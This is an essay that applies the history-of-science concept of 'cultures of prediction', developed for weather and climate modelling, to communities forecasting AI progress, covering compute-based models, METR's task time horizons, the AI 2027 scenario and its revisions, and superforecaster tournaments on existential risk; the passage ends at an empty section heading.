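# Cultures of prediction: a concept from the history of climate science applied to AI forecasting

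## What a culture of prediction is, and how climate modelling became one

A culture of prediction is the shared practices, standards and institutions that a community uses to make forecasts and decide which to trust. The term comes from sociology and the history of science, where researchers first applied it to weather forecasters and later to scientists who model the climate with computers. It covers the technical side of forecasting (equations, data, software) and things that methods textbooks tend to leave out, such as who pays for a forecast, who may put their name to it, what wording it may use and what its readers do with it.

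The concept addresses a problem common to all forecasts, which is that nobody has data about the future to check them against when they are made. People who forecast tomorrow's rain can point to how well their earlier forecasts did. No such record exists for forecasts of the climate in 2100 or the arrival of a new technology, so forecasters must earn trust in some other way, perhaps with a respected theory, a model that reproduces the past, or the standing of an institution.

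### From weather forecasters to climate modellers

The American sociologist Gary Alan Fine proposed the term "culture of prediction" in a 2007 study of weather forecasters. According to *The Cultural Embedding of Foreknowledge in Modern Society* (Dayé, 2021), a review of two later books on prediction, Fine wanted to draw attention to the cultural work that goes into countering the uncertainty of forecasts and any impression that they are presumptuous.

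An early example comes from Britain, where Robert FitzRoy, who ran the government's Meteorological Department, began issuing daily forecasts for five regions of the country in 1861. Scientists then took astronomy as their ideal of prediction, and critics complained that FitzRoy's forecasts fell short of scientific standards. In Prussia, the director of the meteorological service had already dismissed weather forecasting as *Meteoromantie*, a kind of soothsaying. After FitzRoy died in 1865, the Royal Society, Britain's academy of science, severely criticised his system, and the government stopped both the forecasts and the storm warnings. The public protested, and forecasts returned a few years later. The forecasters worked from synoptic charts, which map weather observations from many places at one time. FitzRoy had introduced these charts in 1863, but now the Royal Society vouched for them.

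In 2017 the historian Heymann, the philosopher Gramelsberger and the geographer Mahony applied the idea to computer models in *Cultures of Prediction in Atmospheric and Climate Science*. The volume's thirteen chapters range from the calculation of weather around 1900 to the United Nations climate panel and the safety of Dutch dikes. In Dayé's summary of the second chapter, *Key characteristics of cultures of prediction*, a culture of prediction stabilises claims that would otherwise be highly unstable, because no empirical data about the future exist to support them. People can cite, fund and plan around a forecast that is stable in this sense, even if it is wrong. The concept therefore helps to explain why people trust a forecast, but doesn't settle whether that trust is justified.

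### Five questions

Forecasting communities are easier to compare when the same questions are asked of each. The five questions below were formulated for this comparison, not by the 2017 editors.

1. What is the forecast for?
2. How do forecasters make it?
3. How do they handle its uncertainty?
4. Who counts as competent to make it?
5. What does it change in the world?

One test of how forecasters handle uncertainty is calibration, the agreement between the probabilities they state and how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance to each of 100 events, good calibration means that about 70 of them occur. Good calibration alone does not make forecasts useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. Measuring calibration also requires many forecasts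 whose outcomes are already known.

A forecast can be reflexive, meaning that it affects the events it forecasts. Moore's law, the expectation that the number of components on a computer chip will double about every two years, is a familiar example. Hogan, Laser and Ongweso, in their *Introduction* to three volumes of essays on prediction, take up a 1998 analysis of it by the technology scholars Harro van Lente and Arie Rip. Chip makers used the expectation to guide investment, and it came true because they acted on it.

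### Models for understanding, models for prediction

Until the 1940s, the climatological section of Britain's Meteorological Office mostly gathered and filed records from about 5,000 amateur observers. The physics for more ambitious work already existed, since the Norwegian meteorologist Vilhelm Bjerknes had formulated the fundamental equations of the atmosphere in 1904. But nobody could derive interesting predictions from them (Gramelsberger, Lenhard and Parker 2020, *Philosophical Perspectives on Earth System Modeling*), and Bjerknes relied on separate graphical methods for practical forecasting.

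Computers closed that gap after the Second World War. The mathematician John von Neumann and the meteorologist Carl-Gustaf Rossby won US Navy funding for a project that approximated solutions to the equations on a digital computer. They promised scientific weather forecasts and, beyond those, deliberate modification of the weather and climate, which appealed to the military in the early Cold War. General circulation models grew out of this work. These models divide the atmosphere into a grid of cells and calculate, one time step after another, how air, heat and moisture move between them. Simplified formulas called parameterisations represent processes too small for the grid, such as cloud formation.

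Heymann's *Understanding or prediction* (2017) describes a first generation of climate modellers who, from the 1950s, built models to understand the physics of the atmosphere rather than to make predictions. Around 1970, a new generation began to push for using the models to make long-term projections of climate change. Both uses were controversial. They were also in tension, because someone who wants to understand a mechanism can reduce a model to its essentials, while someone who wants a projection has reason to add whatever might affect the result. The historian of science Amy Dahan describes this tension between explaining and forecasting as a growing source of conflict and compromise.

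There were serious objections to projection. Modellers knew that their simulated atmospheres were unrealistic but could not establish how unrealistic. Helmut Landsberg, a world-renowned climatologist, worried about the credibility of science when researchers drew wide-ranging claims from uncertain models. The British climatologist Hubert Lamb opposed using the models and proposed instead a historical climatology, which used records of past weather to work out how the climate had varied over long periods. In the early 1970s it was far from obvious which kind of expert should speak about the future climate. In 1973 and 1974 Lamb corresponded with editors at *Nature*, *The Ecologist* and the *UNESCO Courier*, among others, who had some say in this because they decided which views reached a wide readership and fitted climate arguments to the environmental and political worries of the day.

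Demand for projections lasted longer than the doubts about them. Over the 1970s and 1980s, climate modellers arguably relaxed two older norms. One was strict accuracy, which no model full of simplifications could meet. The other was that researchers should not publicise results they themselves considered uncertain.

### The Hadley Centre

In Britain, the new kind of climate science gained its own institution in 1990, when the Hadley Centre for Climate Prediction and Research opened at the Meteorological Office. This would have seemed unlikely in February 1980, when Margaret Thatcher's government reluctantly published a report on climate change that its predecessor had commissioned, and Thatcher herself responded coolly. But by September 1988 she was telling the Royal Society that humanity might have begun a huge experiment with the planet, and that any response must rest on science good enough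 "to establish cause and effect".

Two months later the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments, met for the first time in Geneva. John Houghton, head of the Meteorological Office, attended with David Fisk, chief scientist at the Department of the Environment. Four days after the meeting, Houghton sent Fisk a national plan that made modelling the clear priority for new money. Houghton wrote that the reconstruction of past climates from evidence such as tree rings, a field close to Lamb's, "probably needs little or no extra stimulation".

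Some of the Office's directors thought weather forecasting already gave it enough to do. Houghton later recalled that the Ministry of Defence, which funded the Office, would not have paid millions for climate research, but the Department of the Environment would. Its officials already used computer models in arguments over acid rain, and they answered to Conservative ministers who demanded very strong evidence before acting on any environmental problem. Older climate simulations compared one settled climate with another, while newer ones could follow the climate as greenhouse gases built up and give detail for particular regions. Civil servants expected ministers to find the newer simulations more convincing, so the ministers' demand for strong evidence helped determine what sort of model Britain built.

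The culture of prediction in climate modelling varied between countries. The Hadley Centre gave priority to the goals it negotiated with a small circle of policymakers. The National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado left its scientists fairly free to pursue basic research, and the modellers in Hamburg kept their distance from politics.

### How climate modellers forecast, and with what effect

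By 1990, the main purpose of climate projections had become to inform policy. Their readers include governments that can alter the path of emissions, so a projection states how the climate would change if emissions followed a given path.

Making a climate model takes physics and a kind of craft. Modellers start from the fundamental equations, add parameterisations, run the model, compare its behaviour with known data and adjust it, many times. Choices in one part of the model come to depend on choices in another, which makes it hard to tell which result follows from which assumption. Gramelsberger and colleagues compare the feel that modellers develop for their models with that of artisans and engineers who tune machines. They call the result a pragmatic understanding, weaker than a derivation from first principles. Proske and Staab (2026), in *Hello world! An interdisciplinary climate modelling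 course*, cite an estimate that a climate model involves "literally thousands" of choices with no objectively best option. Modellers judge the model mainly by how well it fits observations, a check that forecasters of AI can make only in part.

The IPCC had to invent a vocabulary for uncertainty. Its first report, in 1990, used ordinary prose to distinguish between what the scientists were certain of, what they could calculate with confidence and what they predicted from current models. In 1995, on whether people were already changing the climate, the panel wrote that "the balance of evidence" suggested a "discernible human influence". It first defined terms numerically in its 2001 report on the physical science, where "likely" meant a chance of 66 to 90% and "very likely" 90 to 99%, and it judged that greenhouse gases had "likely" caused most of the warming of the previous fifty years. The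 corresponding judgement about human influence rose to "very likely" in 2007 and "extremely likely" (at least 95%) in 2013, and in 2021 the panel called it unequivocal that people had warmed the planet. For the 2013 report, authors also rated their confidence in a finding separately, based on how strong the evidence was and how far it agreed.

Specialists call this a calibrated language, which can be confusing because forecasters use "calibration" differently. Each IPCC term has a fixed numerical range, so the vocabulary is consistent. Forecasters check calibration by counting how many "likely" outcomes came about, and nobody can do that yet for projections to 2100.

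A numerical uncertainty range also depends on the model that produced it. Thorén and Gerlee (2024), in *Model uncertainty, the COVID-19 pandemic, and the science-policy interface*, describe a forecasting hub in the United States that collected predictions of COVID-19 deaths from several research groups. The groups' models had the same data to learn from, but their predictions differed in certainty purely because of their modelling assumptions. Thorén and Gerlee say that modellers "domesticate" uncertainty when they make a problem manageable by quantifying some doubts and leaving out others. They regard this as mostly unavoidable, but warn that modellers may choose what to leave out to suit the model or the discipline, and so omit what officials may need to know. Similarly, if every climate model lacks some process, the uncertainty range around their projections does not widen to account for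 it.

Only a few institutions in the world can make such projections, because general circulation models need large computers and specialised staff. The IPCC, which assesses what these institutions publish, adds a second group of recognised experts. A climatologist with Lamb's skills could still supply evidence about the past, but could hardly produce the projections that governments had come to expect.

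Proske and Staab credit the models with putting climate change on the political agenda. They also report Heymann and colleagues' criticism that the models sidelined other ways of understanding climate and encourage a global view that narrows the responses people can imagine. Events around the 2015 Paris agreement lend this criticism some support. Between 2010 and 2015, while emissions kept rising, the IPCC published increasingly optimistic scenarios that assumed vast amounts of carbon dioxide would be removed from the air in later decades. The agreement's 1.5 °C goal relied on such scenarios, although the technologies were unproven. Some scientists were shocked that their models now seemed to promote a technical remedy over cuts in emissions. A climate projection can therefore affect the climate it projects, either by alarming governments into cutting emissions or by reassuring them that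 they can wait.

### Two other accounts of the concept

The historian Jamie Pietruska extends the term to the people who use forecasts. In *Looking Forward* (2018), a book on the United States in the late nineteenth century, Pietruska follows prediction through fields that historians usually treat separately: the cotton trade, daily and long-range weather forecasts, economics, and fortune-telling, which had become a craze by the 1870s. Fortune-tellers' customers, most of them women, were sceptical and paid more for the experience than for accuracy. The 2017 editors stress how a culture stabilises forecasts, whereas Pietruska concludes that the spread of forecasting taught Americans to accept uncertainty as part of modern life.

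Dayé finds this convincing. The two accounts may fit different kinds of forecast. A farmer who read the weather forecast every morning saw it fail within a day or so, and could learn how far to rely on it. Readers of a projection for 2100 can't learn this way, so they have to rely more on the reputation of whoever issued it.

Ann Johnson and Johannes Lenhard sort cultures of prediction by their mathematical tools, in a 2024 book that is also called *Cultures of Prediction*. Ward (2025), in a review titled *Ann Johnson and Johannes Lenhard, Cultures of Prediction*, sets out the four types:

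- rational, in which researchers predict from mathematical laws alone;
- empirical, in which they adjust mathematical models to observations;
- iterative–numerical, in which a computer repeats a calculation until it finds or approximates a solution;
- exploratory–iterative, in which researchers use a model's predictions to modify the model, then predict again.

Johnson and Lenhard link the iterative–numerical culture to mainframe computers and the exploratory–iterative culture to the networked personal computers of the 1990s. Hogan and colleagues report that the book also outlines a possible fifth culture, "pure prediction". It relies on deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. People in this culture act on the results without understanding in any depth how the networks produced them.

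Ward admires the classification but reserves judgement on the history. Networked computers do not seem to have mattered much in the book's own chapter on thermodynamics, for instance, although the exploratory–iterative culture developed there too. The types also mix in practice, as Johnson and Lenhard accept. Climate modelling combines physical laws, formulas tuned to observations and repeated numerical calculation in one program. Much AI forecasting rests on human judgement with rather little mathematics, so a classification based on mathematical tools also explains little about why anyone believes the forecasts.

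### Communities that forecast AI

Three communities of AI forecasters are distinct enough to compare. Trend extrapolators extend measured trends into the future, such as growth in compute (the computing power used to train or run an AI system) or in the length of tasks that AI can complete. Superforecasters are people whose past forecasts have proved unusually accurate. Survey researchers send questionnaires to AI specialists and pool their judgements.

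All of them have tried to predict when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. AGI usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual or economically valuable work. Definitions differ on whether that work includes physical labour or only what a person can do at a computer, and on whether the standard is an ordinary worker or the best expert. Two forecasters who disagree only about the definition can give dates many years apart, so a forecast of AGI is of little use without its definition.

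The 2017 volume covers weather, climate and related environmental modelling. It does not extend the concept of cultures of prediction to AI forecasters, and the concept may fit them less well. Climate modellers who disagree about clouds still start from the same equations for the movement of air, whereas AI forecasters have no comparable equations in common.

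## Forecasting AI by extrapolating compute and capability trends

Trend extrapolators take quantities that have grown steadily for years and work out when continued growth would reach a level that matters. They rely on trends because they have no physical laws to start from. Their first influential models extrapolated compute, but since 2025 they have relied more on the length of the tasks that AI can complete.

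### Compute-based models

A compute-based model compares supply with demand. Supply is the effective compute available to the largest training run in year t:

E(t) = S(t) × C(t) × A(t)

Here S is the money spent on the run, C is the number of calculations a dollar buys, and A measures progress in algorithms. A triples if this year's algorithms need a third of the calculations that last year's needed for the same result. Demand is R, the compute needed to train transformative AI, which usually means AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution's. Nobody knows R, so the forecaster gives it a probability distribution that covers many powers of ten. The chance of transformative AI by year t is the probability that R is no larger than E(t).

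Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer spends $100 million on a run and each dollar buys 10¹⁸ calculations, for a total of 10²⁶. Each year spending grows 2.5-fold, calculations per dollar 1.33-fold and algorithmic efficiency threefold, so effective compute grows about tenfold. The forecaster's best guess for R is 10³⁰, with a 68% chance that it lies between 10²⁸ and 10³². Effective compute reaches 10²⁸ after two years, when the forecast probability is 16%. The probability rises to 50% after four years and 84% after six. A best guess of 10³³ would delay the 50% date by three years, or by more than six if effective compute only tripled each year.

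Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used biology to estimate the computation needed to train transformative AI in *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors* (2020). The lowest anchor was the computation that a human brain performs from birth to adulthood, about 10²⁴ calculations. The highest was the computation performed by all animal nervous systems over evolution, about 10⁴¹. Cotra weighted these and several anchors in between, and arrived at a median date of about 2050 for transformative AI. In a 2022 update, Cotra moved the median to about 2040.

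Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, used scaling laws instead of biological comparisons in its Direct Approach of 2023. Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to experiments, that describe how a language model's errors in predicting text shrink as compute grows. Epoch used them to estimate how much compute would make a model's writing indistinguishable from a person's over the length of, say, a scientific paper. It took some of its other inputs from superforecasters.

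Both models are now of historical interest. Forecasters could measure the supply of compute reasonably well, but Cotra's lowest and highest anchors differed by 17 orders of magnitude, and no experiment could show which anchor was right. Once AI agents began to do useful work, forecasters had something more direct to measure.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, supplied the new measure, the 50% time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the time people typically take to complete tasks that an AI model completes with a 50% success rate. It measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent works. An agent with a two-hour horizon is usually several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes.

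METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (T/H)ᵇ)

Here p is the chance of success, T is the time the task takes a person, and b sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. When T equals H, p is one half, so H is the 50% horizon. The curve hides large differences between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third.

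Plotted against release dates, the horizons of the best models have grown exponentially. If the horizon is H₀ today and doubles every D months, then after m months it will be

H(m) = H₀ × 2^(m/D)

METR published the latest figures on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the length of task that models can finish doubles about every 3.6 months. METR's earlier data gave both slower and faster rates, depending on the starting year. When METR enlarged its set of tasks in January, the doubling time was 196 days since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024 (METR, 2026).

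If the 50% horizon is now one work week, the projections come out as follows.

| Doubling time | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 10 work weeks | 102 work weeks |
| 131 days | 7 work weeks | 48 work weeks |
| 196 days | 4 work weeks | 13 work weeks |

Each row continues a trend that someone has measured, and after two years the longest projection is about eight times the shortest. The forecaster has to choose which trend to use. METR found that an exponential fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. It did not try to fit an S-shaped curve, which would level off, because the early part of such a curve looks just like an exponential, so forecasters cannot tell from the data when the growth will end.

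Cotra, who now works at METR, faced this choice in January 2026. The best model then had a horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Because recent growth looked faster, Cotra raised the median forecast to 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of 40. Within weeks, METR estimated the horizon of a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours. In March, Cotra conceded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the forecast already looked much too conservative. Cotra's 80th percentile was about the same as the November figure of a work week.

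Any single horizon estimate is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could already do most of METR's tasks. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks in its January set that were meant to take eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. In March METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake had cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, and in May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update added much longer tasks to raise that limit.

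Estimates of how fast METR's time horizons are growing have proved more robust than estimates of the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. One untested possibility is that METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which could make the doubling time wrong.

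Equal multiples of task length may not be equal steps in ability, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how hard tasks of each length were for AI. Difficulty hardly rose for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long, then climbed steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth in horizons may have required little improvement in ability.

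### From benchmark tasks to real work

METR's tasks are self-contained, and a computer can score most of them. But most jobs involve other people, unclear goals and knowledge built up over months. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or a freelance contractor could do in two hours. It has also found that agents perform substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic checks score it.

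METR tried to measure some of this in its November update. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers have improved coding and mathematics by training on problems with checkable answers, but this method is harder to apply to tasks like choosing a research direction.

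In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam compares extrapolated horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their internal use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam thinks this gap is large enough to discredit the forecasts.

A gap of that size need not delay a forecast much. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which take a year and a half at the current rate. METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields from very different starting points, roughly as one would expect if real work were simply harder. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations imply. If that continues, the gap will keep widening and no fixed delay will correct the forecast. Four months of data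 from one company can't show whether the slower growth will continue, but I expect future data to test this objection first.

### AI 2027 and its revisions

The best-known forecast from this community is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a story about how AI might progress from 2025 until it automates coding and then, over the course of 2027, becomes superintelligent. Kokotajlo and colleagues drew on trend extrapolations, war games and expert feedback, and wrote two endings, one in which developers slow down and one in which they race. Their stated goal was predictive accuracy, and they included many numbers that readers could check. The title misled some people, and in November 2025 the team added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI and that their median dates were somewhat later.

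Most of the AI 2027 team belongs to the AI Futures Project, a small research group that has since publicly revised its forecasts several times. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. They later raised that estimate to about 75% using more data.

By then the group had a formal model, which forecast when an "automated coder" would arrive, meaning AI good enough that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Like Cotra's model, it used effective compute, but it estimated how much was required from METR's horizons. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028. Part of the change came from newer METR data. Kokotajlo had also been impressed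 by Opus 4.6 and lowered the horizon that an automated coder would need from three years to one. At a doubling time of four months, that judgement alone moves the forecast about six months earlier.

The group went further in August, when Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the method had "huge weaknesses", because it was unclear which horizon corresponded to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon did. They added two other measures, AI companies' revenue and the speed-up that AI gives to software engineers.

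The largest surprise came in November from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7 times. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had implied a less than 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They listed possible reasons for their model's failure but reached no firm conclusions.

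On this new measure the world was five months ahead of *AI 2027*, although in February it had seemed well behind. One comparison used benchmark scores and other indicators, and the other used the speed of research, so the result depends heavily on what the forecaster tracks. The group published its errors and its reasons, which lets outsiders see which assumption changed each date. But a forecast that changes every few months may never stay fixed long enough for events to refute it.

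### What the community trusts, and how it tests it

Extrapolators make forecasts to warn the public and to help governments and companies prepare. They trust measured trends, open models and assumptions that anyone can inspect and change. They state uncertainty as percentiles and confidence intervals, but these ranges, like those in climate projections, leave out much of the uncertainty. METR's intervals, for example, cover the uncertainty from sampling tasks and runs, but little of the uncertainty about whether the tasks resemble real work.

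Formal credentials count for less in this kind of AI forecasting than in climate science. Much of the work appears on blogs and forums, and a person with a laptop can challenge it, whereas running a general circulation model takes an institution. ErnestScribbler, who posted the check of METR's human times on the forum LessWrong, had AI write practically all the code. But access to the newest evidence is becoming a credential, because only a few outsiders can see what happens inside the leading AI companies.

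Climate modellers can test their models in ways that extrapolators can match only in part. A climate model is built on physical laws that hold outside the model, whereas no law requires time horizons to double. A climate model should also reproduce the climate of the past. METR's trend reproduces past data in a weaker sense, because METR fitted the curve to those data, which begin only in 2019.

Climate research groups run the same experiments on many models and compare the results. Lifland and colleagues similarly compare several forecasting methods, which give dates for the superhuman researcher from February 2027 to mid-2028. However, most of those methods depend on METR's estimate or on figures from Anthropic, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Extrapolators do have a large advantage over anyone making climate projections for 2100, because their short-range forecasts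 can be proved wrong within weeks, as happened to Cotra.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, calls for compute-based models to face "adversarial scrutiny comparable to that applied in climate modeling", intelligence forecasting and macroeconomics. Outsiders would challenge the models' core assumptions, publish how much the results change when the inputs change, and keep comparing predictions with outcomes. Sarma and colleagues found that the field lacks lasting benchmarks, forecasts with known outcomes for checking calibration, and independent validation of its most influential models.

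Sarma and colleagues also recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. METR's assessment of Anthropic shows why this is difficult. METR is a separate organisation, but it needed Anthropic's cooperation to see the evidence, and Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information before publication. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR could share its main conclusions and say that evidence had been redacted. Even so, readers can't fully check the estimate that most influenced Lifland and colleagues' new dates.

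Sarma and colleagues state that language models from three of the companies in question (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) did most of the drafting of RAND's study, which is odd given the study's advice. The researchers directed the work, corrected errors, including invented citations, and checked every reference. They noticed no consistent bias from the models' errors but acknowledged that the models might share blind spots.

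### Forecasts that attract money

Chip makers helped Moore's law come true by investing to meet it. From the 1990s, industry groups published roadmaps of the technical problems that chip makers had to solve for each new generation of chips. C, the number of calculations a dollar buys, therefore grew partly because firms were trying to meet a forecast.

Predicted AGI dates may have a similar effect through S, the spending term. Investors who expect AGI within a few years have reason to pay for larger data centres, which allow larger training runs. These raise E(t), so supply passes any given requirement sooner. The size of this effect is hard to establish because investors also respond to revenue and to what existing models can do. Sarma and colleagues count capital investment as evidence for the forecasts because investors stand to lose money if they are wrong, but this reasoning is partly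 circular if the investors got their expectations from the forecasts.

The measurements behind the forecast dates reach people with money and influence. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that engineers and businesspeople constantly repost METR's chart of time horizons, and quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who called it "many people's first introduction" to the case that AI will matter greatly.

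Critics go further and argue that the purpose of AGI predictions is to attract money. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, coins the term "deep hype" for promises to transform civilisation at some vague, distant time. Ordinary hype collapses when a product disappoints, but deep hype can last much longer because nobody can check its promises in the present. Meanwhile, the promises keep attracting investment and attention. Belsunces Gonçalves gives venture capital a central role, since venture capitalists fund companies for what they might become. The sense that the opportunity will soon pass also puts pressure on rivals to spend, and makes regulation look like an obstacle to something inevitable.

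This describes some company leaders rather well, since they predict AGI within a few years while raising money to build it. It fits the extrapolators less well, because they attach dates and numbers to their claims and then grade them. Lifland and colleagues also argue for something that would hurt the companies' business. They say that if a superhuman AI researcher is coming in 2027, developers urgently need to pause or slow down, ideally across the whole industry and then under an international agreement. Their forecast assumes no such slowdown, so if governments and companies took the advice, the date would probably be wrong.

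The reply is a better answer to the charge about motives than to the charge about effects. An investor who reads that AI may automate all white-collar work before 2028 can ignore the call for a pause and buy shares in an AI company.

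## Forecasting AI with superforecasters and tournaments

Superforecasters use trends too, but people trust them because they have a scored record on many earlier questions. The practice goes back to 2011, when IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, began a four-year experiment in predicting political and economic events. According to *Asking Better Questions* (2023), Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers entered a team of online volunteers that won easily, even against the intelligence agencies' analysts. Tetlock and Mellers called the most accurate 2% of the volunteers superforecasters and had them work in teams. Tetlock concluded that expertise mattered less than habits of mind, such as readiness to change a forecast when the facts change.

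### Keeping score

Tournament organisers ask questions that have a deadline and an exact rule for deciding the answer, for example whether a country will enter a recession within the next year. Forecasters reply with probabilities. When the outcome is clear, the organisers score each forecast, often with the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question this is

B = (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst scores 1. Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% chance that a central bank will cut interest rates and a 20% chance that a government will fall, and both happen. The scores are (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64, for an average of 0.325. Someone who said 50% both times would have done better, with a score of 0.25, so one confident miss can outweigh a very good forecast.

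Forecasters can't improve their expected score by exaggerating or hedging. If the true chance is q, a forecaster who says p can expect a score of

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The expected score is lowest when p equals q, so forecasters do best by stating their honest belief. Knowledge beyond calibration also improves the score. The calibrated but unhelpful weather forecaster who says "30%" every morning averages 0.21, while one who can predict which days will be rainy gets closer to zero.

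Under the same formula, scoring helps little with rare disasters. If the true chance is 0.38% and a forecaster says 3%, the expected penalty for the error is about 0.0007. Saying 70% when the true chance is 50% adds a penalty of 0.04, almost sixty times as much. Organisers would need a hundred or so comparable cases to tell a 3% risk from a 0.38% one, and no such set exists for human extinction. Nor can anyone score a forecast for 2100 soon enough to learn from it.

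Pooling further improves near-term forecasts because individual errors partly cancel. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) gives error scores for pooled forecasts of 0.146 for superforecasters and 0.195 for ordinary participants. But it warns that tournament questions are much tidier than real-world problems.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In March 2022, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock conceded in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback is slow and good short-term proxies are hard to find. That June, the Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock, still began a tournament on existential risk, with some changes meant to compensate for these problems.

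The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran until October and had 169 participants. Its report counts 80 experts, 32 of them on AI, which leaves 89 superforecasters. A later post by the institute and the researcher Hadshar swaps the numbers of experts and superforecasters. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described the tournament's purpose to Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. People who debate policy already rely on unstated forecasts, and Karger wanted to give them a common set of numbers to argue from.

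Participants first made forecasts alone. They then revised them in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally after seeing other teams' forecasts. They had to explain their reasoning, and those whose teammates found their explanations most useful won cash prizes.

For questions that would resolve by 2030, the organisers paid for accuracy. For later dates, they also asked participants to predict what superforecasters and experts would say, and rewarded them for getting close. Karger and colleagues had tested this method on 1,500 members of the public. Those paid to match superforecasters' answers did about as well as those paid for accuracy, and both groups did better than people with no incentive. However, the test used short-run questions. For 2100, the method rewards people for guessing a group's opinion, which is only useful if the group is right.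 The report relies mainly on the forecasts made without incentives.

AI experts put the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while superforecasters put it at 0.38%. For a catastrophe in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the figures were 12% and 2%. The two groups gave nearly identical answers, around 0.004%, for extinction from natural causes such as an asteroid, so the experts were not more pessimistic about every risk. The groups agreed where a long record of past events supplied a base rate (how often similar events happen), and AI has no such record.

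The two groups' forecasts changed little over four months of argument. The AI experts had begun at 6% and the superforecasters at 0.5%. The experts' figure did fall, but more experts than superforecasters dropped out, which makes the change hard to interpret. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) concludes that neither side materially moved the other. Karger recalled exchanges in which an expert cited a book by the philosopher Toby Ord and a superforecaster replied that one philosopher's opinion was not evidence. I think the two groups disagreed about AI partly because they disagreed about what could justify a probability.

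The Forecasting Research Institute then brought together 22 people with opposed views for a longer discussion of AI alone. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. The organisers looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would bring the groups' forecasts closer. The best question could be expected to close about one percentage point of an initial gap of roughly 25. Much of the disagreement was about timing, since the groups gave fairly similar chances, 40% and 30%, of a very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years.

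### The forecasts meet the results

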